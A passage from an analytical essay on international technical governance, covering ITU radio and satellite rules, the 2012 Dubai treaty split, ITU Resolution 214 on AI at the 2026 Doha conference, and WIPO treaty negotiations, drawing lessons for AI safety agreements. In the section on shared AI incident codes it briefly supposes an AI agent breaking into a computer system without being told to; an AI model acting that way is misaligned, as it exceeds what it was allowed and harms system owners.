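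The governments in this dispute want to keep the system but disagree over who pays for it. The dispute can still do damage, because a queue is of little use if staff take too long to process it.

### Krasner's argument about power

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argues that disputes over global communications have mostly been about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements under which no country can do better without another doing worse. He attributes the outcome to countries' interests and relative power. Earlier research on international institutions had concentrated on market failures, which better knowledge and institutions can help to solve. If Krasner is right, a good forum helps countries reach an agreement, but the strongest countries decide whom the agreement favours.

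The 24 GHz dispute fits the first part of this argument well, because every possible limit favoured either mobile companies or forecasters. It fits the second part less well, because the most powerful country did not get the limit it proposed. The first adopted limit was 20 times stricter than the FCC's proposal, and the later one was about 80 times stricter. American power may have helped to keep the limit looser than the WMO wanted, but NASA and NOAA opposed the FCC. Brad Gillen of CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, complained about this division in May 2019, saying that the administration had already made its decision and that everyone should support it.

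A fair test of the theory requires naming the stronger side in advance, and most people would have named the United States. One could argue afterward that mobile companies are more powerful than weather services, but if "power" means whatever produced the outcome, no case could count against the theory.

The satellite rules give Krasner more support. Launch milestones favour countries with plenty of rockets, above all the United States. The queue favours governments that can prepare large filings quickly, as China now can. A country with neither rockets nor satellite engineers gains little from the rules, although they appear neutral.

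A powerful country can also depart from the rules at home. The Radio Regulations limit how strongly low-orbit constellations can transmit, to protect satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator. In January 2026, the FCC let SpaceX exceed these limits within the United States while the agency considers new rules, according to New Space Economy. Changing the limits worldwide is harder because the United States cannot do it alone. The change is not on the agenda for the 2027 conference, and the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) advises the United States to start building coalitions at the regional level. China may support a change because it is building its own constellations too.

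Power matters less when countries have little invested. On 26 November 2026, the Doha conference adopted the ITU's first Plenipotentiary resolution on radio for lunar exploration. China, Russia and Brazil had proposed it, according to *中俄巴联合推动国际电信联盟月球探索新决议在2026年全权代表大会顺利通过* (2026), a statement by China's industry ministry (MIIT). Ten countries have filed plans for lunar networks. The resolution calls for research and cooperation but does not divide up frequencies, so rivals had little to dispute. The 2027 conference will consider the lunar frequencies.

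Across these cases, Krasner's account explains what countries argue about better than it explains who wins. Strong countries can send larger delegations, launch more satellites and follow their own spectrum rules at home. But decisions are made by consensus on a fixed agenda, so even the strongest countries have to look for allies.

### AI rules with the same structure

Shared codes for AI incidents would resemble a frequency plan. Governments might agree on one code for the theft of a model and another for an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without being told to. They could then combine their reports and notice when the same failure appeared in several countries. Each government would argue for the categories it already uses, but once they agreed on a list, a country that used different codes would mostly make its own reports less useful. The codes would not require anyone to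 report an incident, so embarrassing ones might still go unreported.

A common format for test results would work in a similar way. It could require evaluators to record which version of a model they tested, how many attempts they allowed and which tools the model could use. A country that refused to use it would make it harder for its developers to get their results accepted abroad. Neither rule needs penalties to work, and the ITU's experience suggests that rivals could agree on both.

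A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more like the 24 GHz noise limit. A mobile operator doesn't suffer directly when its transmitters spoil a satellite's measurements, and an AI developer may profit from a model that helps someone attack another country. Governments agreed to limit the noise because they wanted a worldwide 5G market. An AI limit would probably need a comparable reward, such as access to other countries' markets for models that pass the tests. Even then, the 2019 compromise suggests the limit would be looser than many safety researchers recommend and would exempt models already on sale.

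## What happened when the ITU took up internet and AI policy

ITU members have argued for decades about who should govern the internet, a question that engineers cannot answer by measurement, as they can with the level of radio noise. The argument reached a critical point in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on telecommunication services between countries.

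### From telephone calls to the internet

Governments had agreed the existing version of the treaty in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries still had a state telephone monopoly. It mainly dealt with how these monopolies connected international calls and shared the revenue. If someone in France called Brazil, the French operator charged the customer and paid the Brazilian operator a share. The treaty did not mention the internet, but it let operators make "special arrangements" on their own terms, and internet companies later relied on this freedom to send traffic across borders.

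By 2012 many governments wanted more from the treaty. Operators in poorer countries were losing income from international calls as people moved to internet services. Russia, China and several Arab states also objected to the way the internet's names and addresses were managed. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, managed them under a contract with the American government. The United States and its allies defended what they call the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and campaigners take part in decisions alongside governments.

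Delegations went to Dubai with proposals on all of these subjects. Most of the ambitious ones failed.

| What some delegations wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Equal rights for all states to manage internet names, numbers and addresses | Nothing in the treaty; a separate, non-binding resolution says governments should have an equal role in internet governance |
| A right for governments to know which routes traffic takes | Nothing; operators still agree on routes among themselves |
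| Payment by the sender of internet traffic to the network that receives it | Nothing; operators still negotiate commercial terms |
| Duties on network security | An article telling states to try to keep international networks secure and robust |
| Duties to fight spam | An article saying states should try to limit unsolicited bulk messages |

The two new articles are mild, and the treaty's opening provisions exclude the content of communications from its scope. The American delegation still objected. A filter has to examine messages to recognize spam, so a government could cite the article on spam as a reason to inspect its citizens' email. Supporters could reply that governments inclined to do this had never needed a treaty to justify it.

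### The vote in Dubai

Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, had promised beforehand that the conference would work by consensus. Consensus broke down over two nights. At about half past one in the morning on 13 December, the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegations to raise their nameplates so that he could gauge support for the internet resolution. More delegations supported it than opposed it, and Al Ghanim treated it as adopted. When Spain asked whether this had been a vote, he said it had not.

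That evening delegates turned to a sentence that African states wanted in the preamble. It recognized every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under sanctions supported it because foreign companies had cut off some of their services. Opponents saw it as giving a right to governments just after the text had mentioned human rights. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced it could not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others followed.

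On 14 December, 89 states signed and 55 did not. Converge Digest headlined its article *World Conference on Telecommunications Ends without Support from Major Players*. Russia, China, Brazil, Nigeria and South Korea signed, while the United States, Japan, India, Kenya and every member of the European Union did not. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Korea do not fit the usual account of a quarrel between Western and authoritarian governments.

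The conference would probably have split even without the vote, only later. The United States had said for months that it would not accept a treaty covering the internet, and by 13 December the security article, the spam article and the resolution were all in the package. Still, delegates at the ITU's radio conferences try hard to avoid votes, and a more patient chair might have found wording that everyone could accept.

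The majority also gained little from winning the vote. With 77 votes, it could add a sentence to the treaty's preamble, but it could not make the other side accept the treaty. The states that wanted new internet rules failed to bind the United States, where many of the largest internet companies were based.

### Two treaties and sixteen meetings

The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015 for the states that had accepted it, and the 1988 version remained in force for the rest. Under the general law of treaties, two countries that have both accepted the newer version apply it to each other. If only one has, they apply the older version, provided both are parties to it. Saudi Arabia therefore has one set of obligations towards Russia and another towards Germany.

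Governments have since created three successive expert groups to consider what to do about the treaty. According to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), the first group met four times in 2017 and 2018, the second six times from 2019 to 2022, and the third six times from 2023 to January 2026. The third group could not agree whether its mandate allowed it to go through the treaty one provision at a time.

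It did collect some evidence on whether anyone uses the regulations. European governments surveyed operators in their region and found none that used them, and no company that had had problems because there were two treaties. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of mostly former Soviet states, surveyed its own region and found operators that refer to the regulations in their contracts. Each side's survey supported the position it already held, but both findings may be true. European operators might rely on commercial contracts while operators in Central Asia still use the treaty as a template.

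The group ended with four options and no consensus on any of them: drop the subject, drop it until governments agree on how to proceed, set up a fourth group, or hold a new treaty conference.

The RCC wants the conference. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations* (2026) lists Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom among those that proposed next steps at the last meeting. In a statement annexed to the group's report, the RCC argues that states with no interest in the treaty should not stop others from improving it, since no state would have to accept the new version. It adds that richer countries make technology agreements among themselves, an alternative that many developing countries don't have.

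The complaint about exclusion has some merit, and resembles the complaint that most UN members take part in none of the main AI agreements. But under the proposed remedy, a majority could again write a treaty that the most important countries ignored, as happened in Dubai. Council of the EU (2026), a statement of the European Union's position adopted that June, opposes both a new conference and a broad revision.

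AI is already part of this dispute. Some members of the expert group wanted a revised treaty to cover it, along with cybersecurity and satellite constellations, while others thought a treaty too inflexible for fast-moving technology. Hill, a participant in the group, submitted a paper calling for AI "red lines" and proposed treaty language on AI used in international telecommunication networks. His proposal, which got no further than an annex, would have required states to ensure that AI never had full autonomous control of critical systems, and to try to make developers disclose their training data and model designs. The first requirement is effectively an AI safety standard, although it covers only telecommunications.

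The split has done little visible damage. Calls still connect between countries that follow different versions of the treaty, because companies had replaced much of it with private contracts. AI safety rules would have no such substitute if rival groups of states adopted different treaties. A developer in one group would gain nothing from a private contract that obliged it to hold back a dangerous model, and people in both groups would be at risk if it released one.

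Governments that could not agree on an ITU telecommunications treaty in 2012 still revised the ITU's Radio Regulations in 2015, 2019 and 2023. A political failure in one part of a technical body therefore need not spread to the others. For the same reason, success with radio is weak evidence about how the same governments would handle AI.

### New IP and facial recognition

Two episodes from 2019 suggest that voluntary standards only partly avoid this problem, even though governments can ignore the ones they dislike.

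In September 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, with Chinese operators and the industry ministry, proposed that the ITU study a "New IP" to succeed the internet protocol, the rules by which computers address and forward data. Huawei argued that remote surgery and holographic calls would need data to arrive within a guaranteed time, which today's internet generally does not provide. Critics answered that engineers could extend the existing protocols. They also feared that the new design would make it easier for an operator or a government to cut off a particular user.

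Part of the quarrel was about which organization should do the work. Engineers develop internet protocols at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone may take part and governments have no special status. Moving the work to the ITU would have given governments more influence, even if the resulting standard was voluntary. The ITU never adopted New IP, but related ideas came back under other names. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) still lists "alternative network models" among the subjects to watch, and opposes any that would centralize control over routing and addressing in the ITU. The Internet Society has its own interest in this because it is the IETF's institutional home.

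In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ITU standards are voluntary, but many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia base their own policy on them, so the standards could influence which systems police forces there bought. Human rights groups complained that some drafts went beyond technical specifications to cover how the systems should be used. The ITU has nevertheless approved several Recommendations on video surveillance.

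One likely reason for the difference is that New IP threatened organizations with plenty of protocol engineers, who could answer it point by point. People filmed by surveillance cameras, by contrast, have no delegation to an ITU study group, and campaigners seldom have the staff to follow one. Large AI developers would contest a testing standard that made their models look dangerous, but one that missed harms to people without representation might pass with little opposition.

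The ITU's standardization assembly in 2024 followed a similar pattern. The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's naming system, thought it went surprisingly well for supporters of the global internet, but only after they pushed back against several proposals. It also thought the assembly had left the ITU well placed to standardize emerging technologies, at the risk of duplicating work done elsewhere.

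### The AI resolution

The ITU's main political text on AI is *Resolution 214* (2022), on AI and telecommunications. It began as two Western proposals to the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, one from the United States and Canada and one from European governments, which delegates combined. The resolution recognizes the ITU as the UN's specialized agency for telecommunications and information technology, which gives it a reason to work on AI, while acknowledging that other UN organizations also have roles.

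A resolution of this kind guides what the ITU's staff and study groups work on, so changing a few words can start or stop a programme. It is not a treaty and needs no ratification. Under this resolution, the ITU has done a large body of work, mostly on AI in networks. The ITU's March 2026 report on the resolution sorts this work into three pillars. One is titled "Standards and Policy", which would have stood out to any government that wanted the ITU to stay out of policy.

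Before the Doha conference the United States proposed to rewrite the resolution. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, described the proposal a week before the conference opened, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. By Rutkowski's account, it would have made three changes:

- It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
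- It would have removed references to shared concerns.
- It would have prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The new term is puzzling because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and very little of the ITU's work concerns that. Taken literally, the change would have left a resolution about predicting call quality and managing networks with almost nothing to apply to. But the new term may have been just another name for AI in general.

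The prohibition would have mattered more. An ITU study group could presumably have gone on comparing AI systems for telephone companies, but a common code for reporting AI incidents might well have counted as governance. So might any test with a pass mark, since setting one means judging how much risk is acceptable. If so, the ITU would have been barred from working on much of what an AI safety standard contains, including voluntary parts that don't harm anyone's commercial interests.

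Other evidence makes Rutkowski's account plausible. Eun-Ju Kim, who held senior posts at the ITU from 2000 to 2025, wrote in a Korean article for inews24 (2026) that the American representative opposed a larger ITU role in regulating and controlling AI. Opposing a larger role is milder than forbidding work the ITU might already be doing. Earlier in the year, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to the American news site Common Dreams. The proposal was also consistent with Trump's speech to the UN that September.

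Five other proposals, which Rutkowski calls modest, addressed the same resolution. They came from the African group, the Arab group, European administrations, Australia, and, jointly, China, India and Vietnam. Kim says Australia wanted the ITU's AI for Good programme to be more transparent and financially sustainable, with closer supervision by the ITU's Council. Europe and the United States had both proposed texts for the original resolution in 2022. Four years later, Europe suggested small edits, while the United States wanted to remove much of what the two had agreed.

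The Internet Society took a position between these. It supported ITU studies of AI as long as they kept to the ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate other bodies' work. However, that remit is in dispute. The Internet Society notes that the ITU began with telecommunications and has expanded into information technology and internet-related studies since 1998.

### What governments adopted in Doha

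The conference ended on 27 November 2026. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI. According to CircleID, 158 of the 179 states that attended (88%) signed the Final Acts, the conference's collected decisions. In Dubai, 62% of the states entitled to sign did so. The comparison makes Doha look better than it should, because nobody had expected it to change the ITU's founding treaties and most of what delegates signed was guidance for the organization.

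The final wording of Resolution 214 is not public, but the summary that Gibson reproduces gives some indication of it. The summary refers to "AI technologies" rather than super intelligence, and it links the new standards and best practices to more efficient and resilient communications. Its list of priorities does not include governance, regulation or ethics.

Since delegates worked by consensus, the United States must have accepted the result, which makes a broad new mandate on AI policy unlikely. The other governments also had to accept it, so an outright ban on governance work seems unlikely too. Delegates probably agreed on a text that the two sides can interpret differently. If so, the dispute will return whenever a study group proposes something that looks like regulation.

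The outcome for Resolution 146, which governs the review of the 2012 and 1988 treaties, is harder to determine. Some governments went to Doha wanting to reopen negotiations and others wanting to end the review. African countries submitted an amendment to the resolution on 7 November, two days before the opening, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how governments settled the matter. A decision to hold another conference like Dubai's would have been major news, so its absence from the announced priorities suggests that governments put the question off again.

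Governments did reach an agreement in Doha, but on the parts of AI policy where they had the least to disagree about. The announced results did not cover whether the ITU should help decide which AI systems are too dangerous.

### Are the disputes fading?

*ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. Fiona Alexander, the American official who managed the end of the government's contract with ICANN in 2016, thinks that ending it removed the charge that Washington controlled the internet. Alexander also thinks that open battles between democracies and authoritarian states over internet governance are fading at the ITU, and that the American position has mostly prevailed. Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating there despite their quarrels elsewhere.

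The elections in Doha support part of this. Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran unopposed for a second term as Secretary-General. Candidates from Japan and France will lead the standardization and radio sectors, and Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated the Zimbabwean head of the development sector. But the deputy Secretary-General will be from Bahrain, a monarchy, so to say that democracies control the whole leadership would overstate it.

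Russia failed to win a seat on either the ITU's Radio Regulations Board or its 48-member Council. Its candidate for the Board got 58 votes, while the winners from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan got 111 and 70, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). The votes are better evidence of countries' views on the war in Ukraine than of their views on the internet, and Ukraine's ambassador presented them that way. A UN diplomat thought Russia's chances in such elections were improving as some states sought normal relations with it again. China, whose views on internet governance Alexander groups with Russia's, won seats on both bodies.

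The ITU's elected officials do not decide what it may do either. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. During his term, New IP failed and governments adopted Resolution 214, which was based on American, Canadian and European proposals. If a Chinese Secretary-General could not deliver New IP, an American one may be unable to keep the ITU out of AI policy or bring it in.

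The companies and engineers who write much of the ITU's technical output have even less say over its mandate. They can attend the Plenipotentiary Conference only as observers, with no vote and few chances to speak. Governments decide every four years what a study group is allowed to study, even if it works as a technical body from day to day.

Alexander is probably right that the argument over internet names has become somewhat less heated. But some governments still want to reopen the telecommunications treaty, now including African states, which have nobody among the ITU's five elected leaders. On AI, the United States is also in a different position from 2012, when it was resisting new powers for the ITU and could win by refusing to sign. In 2026 it was asking other governments to remove work they already supported, and it needed their consent.

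Good leadership at the ITU would help whichever side prevailed, and Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with making the organization more transparent and producing a budget surplus. Kim is more critical. The ITU accepted 87.1% of the recommendations it received from the UN's inspectors between 2017 and 2024, but by January 2026 it had carried out only 40.3% of those it had accepted. The average was 81.2%, and the ITU ranked last of 28 organizations. The recommendations concern management rather than technology, so the ITU's record on them is little evidence of the quality of its standards. But that record counts against an organization that might one day have to check whether others have kept their promises on AI.

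## Why some WIPO treaties were concluded and others stalled

The ITU's radio rules and its telecommunications treaty were negotiated at different conferences with different working practices, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. WIPO's negotiations are easier to compare because nearly the same states take part in each, under much the same procedure. Between 2000 and 2024, governments concluded treaties on patent paperwork, books for blind readers, genetic resources and the registration of designs. In that period they also gave up on a treaty about which inventions qualify for a patent, and they are still negotiating one for broadcasters.

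### Patent paperwork and patent criteria

Governments have tried to harmonize both the formalities and the substance of patent law. According to *Patent Law Harmonization*, a history by the US patent office (USPTO), the talks began in 1983 with a proposal to study one substantive question and grew into a draft treaty, which a diplomatic conference failed to conclude in 1991.

Governments then set aside the substance of patent law and negotiated the Patent Law Treaty, adopted in June 2000, which deals with what an inventor has to file. To secure a filing date, which usually decides who applied first, applicants need only say they want a patent, give a name or contact details, and supply something that looks like a description of the invention. The treaty also limits the formalities that patent offices can demand and gives applicants who miss certain deadlines another chance. It leaves each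 country free to decide what can be patented.

During the Patent Law Treaty talks in 1999, Colombia proposed a substantive requirement that applicants show they had permission to use genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, on which their invention relied. Governments sent the question to a new committee, which took until 2024 to produce a treaty. The Patent Law Treaty left out this requirement and entered into force in 2005. It has more than 40 parties, including the United States and Japan but not China.

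In November 2000, five months after finishing its work on formalities, WIPO's patent committee returned to the substance of patent law. According to WIPO, members at first limited the planned Substantive Patent Law Treaty to matters that decide whether an office grants a patent. These included the definition of prior art (everything already known to the public), novelty (the invention is not in the prior art) and inventive step (it would not have been obvious to a specialist). The draft then grew, and in WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty* (2003) and *Summary by the Chair* (2004), the disputed wording appears in square brackets or as a list of alternatives.

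| Clause | What governments disagreed about |
|---|---|
| Article 2, exceptions | Whether states could depart from the treaty only for security, or also to protect health, nutrition, the environment, genetic resources and "sectors of vital importance" |
| Article 9, grace period | Whether inventors could publish six or 12 months before applying, and whether they had to claim this right expressly |
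| Article 10, description | Whether a specialist "in the country of grant" had to be able to follow it, which would require more detail for countries with less technical expertise |
| Article 12(1), subject matter | Whether to include the words "in all fields of technology", which affects inventions with no technical element, such as business methods |
| Article 12(4), usefulness | Whether an invention had to suit industry, suit any commercial or economic activity, or have a "specific, substantial and credible utility" |
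| Article 12(5), exclusions | Which inventions a state could refuse to patent |

Some of these disputes were between rich countries. Suppose a scientist describes an invention at a conference in January and applies for a patent in September. With a 12-month grace period, the scientist can still get the patent. With a six-month period, or none, as in Europe, the scientist's own talk counts as prior art and prevents the patent. The United States had a grace period and gave patents to the first to invent, while other countries gave them to the first to file, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO patent committee cautiously opens talks on new work programme* (2006). Many delegations would accept a grace period only if all countries agreed to adopt first-to-file.

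In May 2004 the United States, Japan and the European Patent Office proposed negotiating prior art, the grace period, novelty and inventive step before the rest of the draft treaty. They argued that common definitions would improve the quality of patents and save patent offices from repeating each other's work. A number of other delegations refused because they wanted to negotiate the whole draft together, including public health and the origin of genetic resources. The chair concluded that consensus on either approach was unlikely.

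WIPO's Director General tried again in February 2005 with an informal meeting in Casablanca of 20 member states and some regional offices. The meeting produced much the same four topics. Shashikant (2005), reporting for a news service critical of the plan, wrote that it had sidelined developing countries' proposals on disclosure and genetic resources. The committee rejected the plan that June, and an American official said the United States would look at ways to harmonize patent law outside WIPO, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Agreement Out Of Reach In WIPO Patent Harmonisation Talks*.

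In March 2006 governments held a three-day open forum, and in April they met for three days to agree a work programme. WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* (2006) reports that Ron Marchant, the British official who chaired the close of the April meeting, concluded, "It is not yet the time." That autumn the General Assembly put the talks on hold. The committee returned to substantive questions in 2010, under headings such as "patent quality" and "patents and health", but it has not produced a treaty.

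### The Development Agenda

The patent talks coincided with a wider argument about WIPO's purpose. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil proposed a Development Agenda, and about a dozen other countries joined them as the "Friends of Development". They argued that stronger intellectual property rights were not good for every country at every stage of development, and that poorer countries needed room to copy technology, buy cheap medicines and set their own exceptions. In 2007 the General Assembly adopted 45 recommendations and created a committee to follow them up. Under one, negotiations on new rules should take account of countries' different levels of development.

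The same governments were resisting the small patent package at the same time and on the same grounds. Accepting the four topics first would have given the United States, Japan and Europe what they most wanted and left developing countries with little to trade for a disclosure rule. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the breakdown was due to the treaty's subject and how much to its timing. But the 1991 conference failed 13 years before anyone proposed the Development Agenda, and the American first-to-invent rule was a central obstacle there. So the substance of patent law was already hard to agree on when the main dispute was among rich countries.

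### The broadcasting treaty

Broadcasters want protection against people who steal their signals, for example by capturing a live football match and streaming it from a website. WIPO's copyright committee has discussed a treaty on this since 1998. In 2006 and 2007 the General Assembly told the committee to limit the treaty to broadcasters "in the traditional sense" and to protection of the signal itself, and to agree on the treaty's aims and scope before recommending a diplomatic conference.

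Most of the dispute is about what happens after somebody records the signal. Article 7 of the current draft would let broadcasters forbid others to record their broadcasts, and Article 8 would extend protection to stored programmes that people watch on demand. A library might then need a channel's permission to record its broadcast of a film for the library's archive, even if the film's copyright has expired. Article 11 contains exceptions that could prevent this, but governments disagree about whether those should be compulsory.

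Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), from an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, gives the positions in May 2026:

- The United States would accept only one right, to authorize simultaneous retransmission of a live signal. Canada wanted to set aside points on which consensus was impossible for now, including the articles on recordings.
- Britain wanted rights that covered catch-up services and other on-demand television. The European Union and Japan have long been the treaty's main champions.
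- The African Group opposed Article 8, questioned Article 7 and wanted compulsory exceptions. It also wanted companies that transmit only over the internet left out unless a country chose to include them.
- Brazil proposed to drop the subject if members failed again to agree on a conference, and to spend the time on copyright online and AI.

The African Group also said it would support a diplomatic conference only if governments made equal progress on a binding agreement on copyright exceptions for libraries, education, research and people with disabilities. The European Union opposes a binding agreement but will discuss a non-binding one, according to Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*.

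Much of the text is undisputed. WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026) records that in December 2025 seven articles raised no concerns and four more had support in principle. In May 2026 the committee asked its chair to set out options on the remaining disagreements for a session due to end on 4 December 2026.

Observers drew opposite conclusions from the May meeting. Wolters Kluwer saw the decision to write down alternatives as a breakthrough, whereas Third World Network described a continued deadlock and the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 at WIPO* found members "far from consensus". Writing down the alternatives is a better method than that of earlier drafts, which kept repeating the disputed articles without reflecting the objections to them, but it doesn't narrow the disagreement between the United States and Britain.

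### A treaty for blind readers

The same committee has settled questions of substance in one treaty, which concerned blind people's access to books. Copyright law in many countries prevented charities from making braille or audio editions without permission, or from sending them abroad. A charity in Spain with a large audio library, for example, might have been unable to lend its recordings to readers in Argentina. Campaigners called the resulting shortage a "book famine", and the World Blind Union estimated that publishers made well under a tenth of books available in a form blind people could read.

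Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty in 2009, using a text the World Blind Union had drafted. The European Union and the United States at first preferred a non-binding recommendation, and publishers and film studios worried that a treaty would set a precedent for other exceptions to copyright. The campaign had an unusually strong case and a famous supporter, the singer Stevie Wonder, who appealed to WIPO's members in person in 2010. Governments adopted the treaty in Marrakesh in June 2013, and 51 states signed it at the end of the conference.

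They made the treaty acceptable by cutting it down and leaving some choices open:

- It covers text, musical notation and illustrations but not films.
- It covers people who cannot read ordinary print, including people with dyslexia or who cannot hold a book, but not deaf people.
- A country may limit the exception to works that readers cannot buy in an accessible form on reasonable terms.
- A country may require payment to the copyright owner.

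The Marrakesh Treaty has been in force since 2016 and has more than 90 parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, which counts as one party. WIPO's copyright committee has made less progress on exceptions for people with disabilities the treaty does not cover. These exceptions have been on the agenda of every session since 2012, but in 2026 members were still deciding what kind of document to write.

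### The two treaties of 2024

The committee that took over Colombia's question finally produced a treaty on 24 May 2024. It requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of any genetic resources their invention is based on, and to name the Indigenous people or local community that provided any associated traditional knowledge it is based on. The United States resisted these requirements for years, as Managing IP's *WIPO edges towards genetic resources breakthrough despite US holdout* reported.

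The legal blog Infojustice describes the treaty as a balance between countries that wanted more disclosure and those that wanted to protect patent holders. Disclosure is compulsory, but a state may cancel a patent for failure to disclose only if the applicant acted fraudulently. Patent offices do not have to check whether a disclosure is true. The treaty also creates no duty to share profits with the communities concerned, although many developing countries had wanted such a duty for longer than they had wanted disclosure.

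Adopting the text proved easier than getting countries to join. The treaty has at least 42 signatories, based on the combined lists of WIPO (2026) and the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*). It needs 15 states to ratify or accede before it enters into force, and by August 2026 only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had done so. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea, which together receive more than three-quarters of the world's patent applications, have not signed. In *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, Wendland calls for a group of supportive countries to bring the treaty into force and protect it from states that want to undermine it.

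In November 2024 governments adopted the Riyadh Design Law Treaty, which covers applications to protect the appearance of products, such as a chair or a phone, in roughly the way the Patent Law Treaty covers applications for inventions. According to the National Law Review, it sets a closed list of what an office may ask of an applicant, uniform rules on filing dates and relief for missed deadlines. The African Group had held up the talks for years because it wanted to let countries require disclosure of traditional knowledge and cultural expressions used in a design. The final text lets a country ask for this information where it is relevant to whether the design qualifies for protection, but does not oblige any country to do so.

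Negotiators also left the length of protection out of the treaty. One draft would have required at least 15 years, and another would have let countries choose between 15 years and the 10 already required by the World Trade Organization. Governments could not agree, so they dropped both proposals, according to IPwars' *A Designs Law Treaty* (2024). They did accept a compulsory 12-month grace period, as the law firm Kilpatrick explains in *What the New Riyadh Design Law Treaty Means for Product Innovators*. A grace period is a matter of substance, and the patent committee tried for years without agreeing on how long one should last.

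WIPO's *Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2026) lists 28 signatories, including Britain and Switzerland but not the United States, China, Japan or any member of the European Union. This treaty also needs 15 parties to enter into force, and by July 2026 Albania, El Salvador, Georgia and Saudi Arabia had joined, according to Overheid.nl's *Riyadh Design Law Treaty*. Both treaties are less than three years old, and the Marrakesh Treaty took three years to enter into force, so the low numbers are not yet a sign of failure.

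### Four explanations

Four features might explain why some negotiations succeeded: a narrow scope, a focus on procedure, a bargain across issues, or a sympathetic group with a public campaign. The table shows which of these each negotiation had. A failed negotiation cannot contain a completed bargain, so the table records a bargain wherever governments tied the treaty to another demand.

| Treaty | Result | Narrow scope | Mainly procedure | Tied to another demand | Sympathetic group and campaign |
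|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent Law Treaty | Concluded 2000 | Yes | Yes | No; governments moved Colombia's demand elsewhere | No |
| Marrakesh | Concluded 2013 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic resources | Concluded 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Design law | Concluded 2024 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Substantive Patent Law Treaty | On hold since 2006 | No, but a narrow version also failed | No | Yes | No |
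| Broadcasting | Under discussion since 1998 | No, although a narrow version is available | No | Yes | No |

A narrow scope seems to be necessary for a treaty to succeed, but it doesn't explain why governments sometimes accept a small treaty and sometimes refuse it. All four successes were narrow, but the 2004 patent package had only four topics and still failed. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International argues in *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026) that broadcasters could have had a more limited treaty at any time in the past two decades. If so, they and their allies preferred to hold out for more. Narrowness is also partly a result of successful negotiation, because delegates cut whatever they can't agree on.

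The distinction between procedure and substance fits the outcomes better. Governments concluded a treaty on patent procedure in 2000, but talks on the substance of patent law failed in 1991 and 2006. They also adopted a treaty on trademark formalities in Singapore in March 2006, about two weeks before that year's patent talks broke down. The clear exception is the Marrakesh treaty, which changed what people may do with a copyrighted book. The grace period in the design treaty is a smaller exception.

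Sympathy for the people who benefited helps to explain that exception. Few governments wanted to be seen blocking books for blind people, and the cost to publishers was small. Indigenous communities also had a strong moral claim, but it took them 24 years to get a treaty. Governments adopted the treaty on simpler design applications without any public campaign for it. A campaign may therefore be a way to win a treaty on substantive rules, but it isn't needed for one on procedure.

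Bargaining across issues fits the cases worst. In theory it should work well where everyone has a veto. Suppose that common patent criteria are worth 3 to rich countries and −1 to developing ones, while a disclosure rule is worth 3 to developing countries and −1 to rich ones. Each side would veto the other's proposal on its own, but both would gain 2 from adopting the two together. But if the disclosure rule is worth −4 to rich countries instead of −1, the package leaves them worse off and they veto that too.

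In both failures, one group of governments refused to proceed unless it got something else in return, and the other side would not grant it. The broadcasting talks are harder still because the European Union might one day trade copyright exceptions for a broadcasting treaty, but the United States could block the deal. It wants neither a broad broadcasting treaty nor, so far, a binding treaty on exceptions. In the successful genetic resources treaty, both halves of the trade concerned the same patents and took effect together, so neither side had to trust the other to deliver later. The General Assembly had also approved the two diplomatic conferences of 2024 in a single session, which gave rich countries a stake in one and developing countries a stake in the other.

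Six treaties are too few to establish why some were concluded and others stalled. The four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and several of the entries are judgement calls. A different selection of treaties would also change the result. For example, in 1996 WIPO's members concluded two treaties that set substantive rules on copyright and related rights online, without a comparable public campaign for either.

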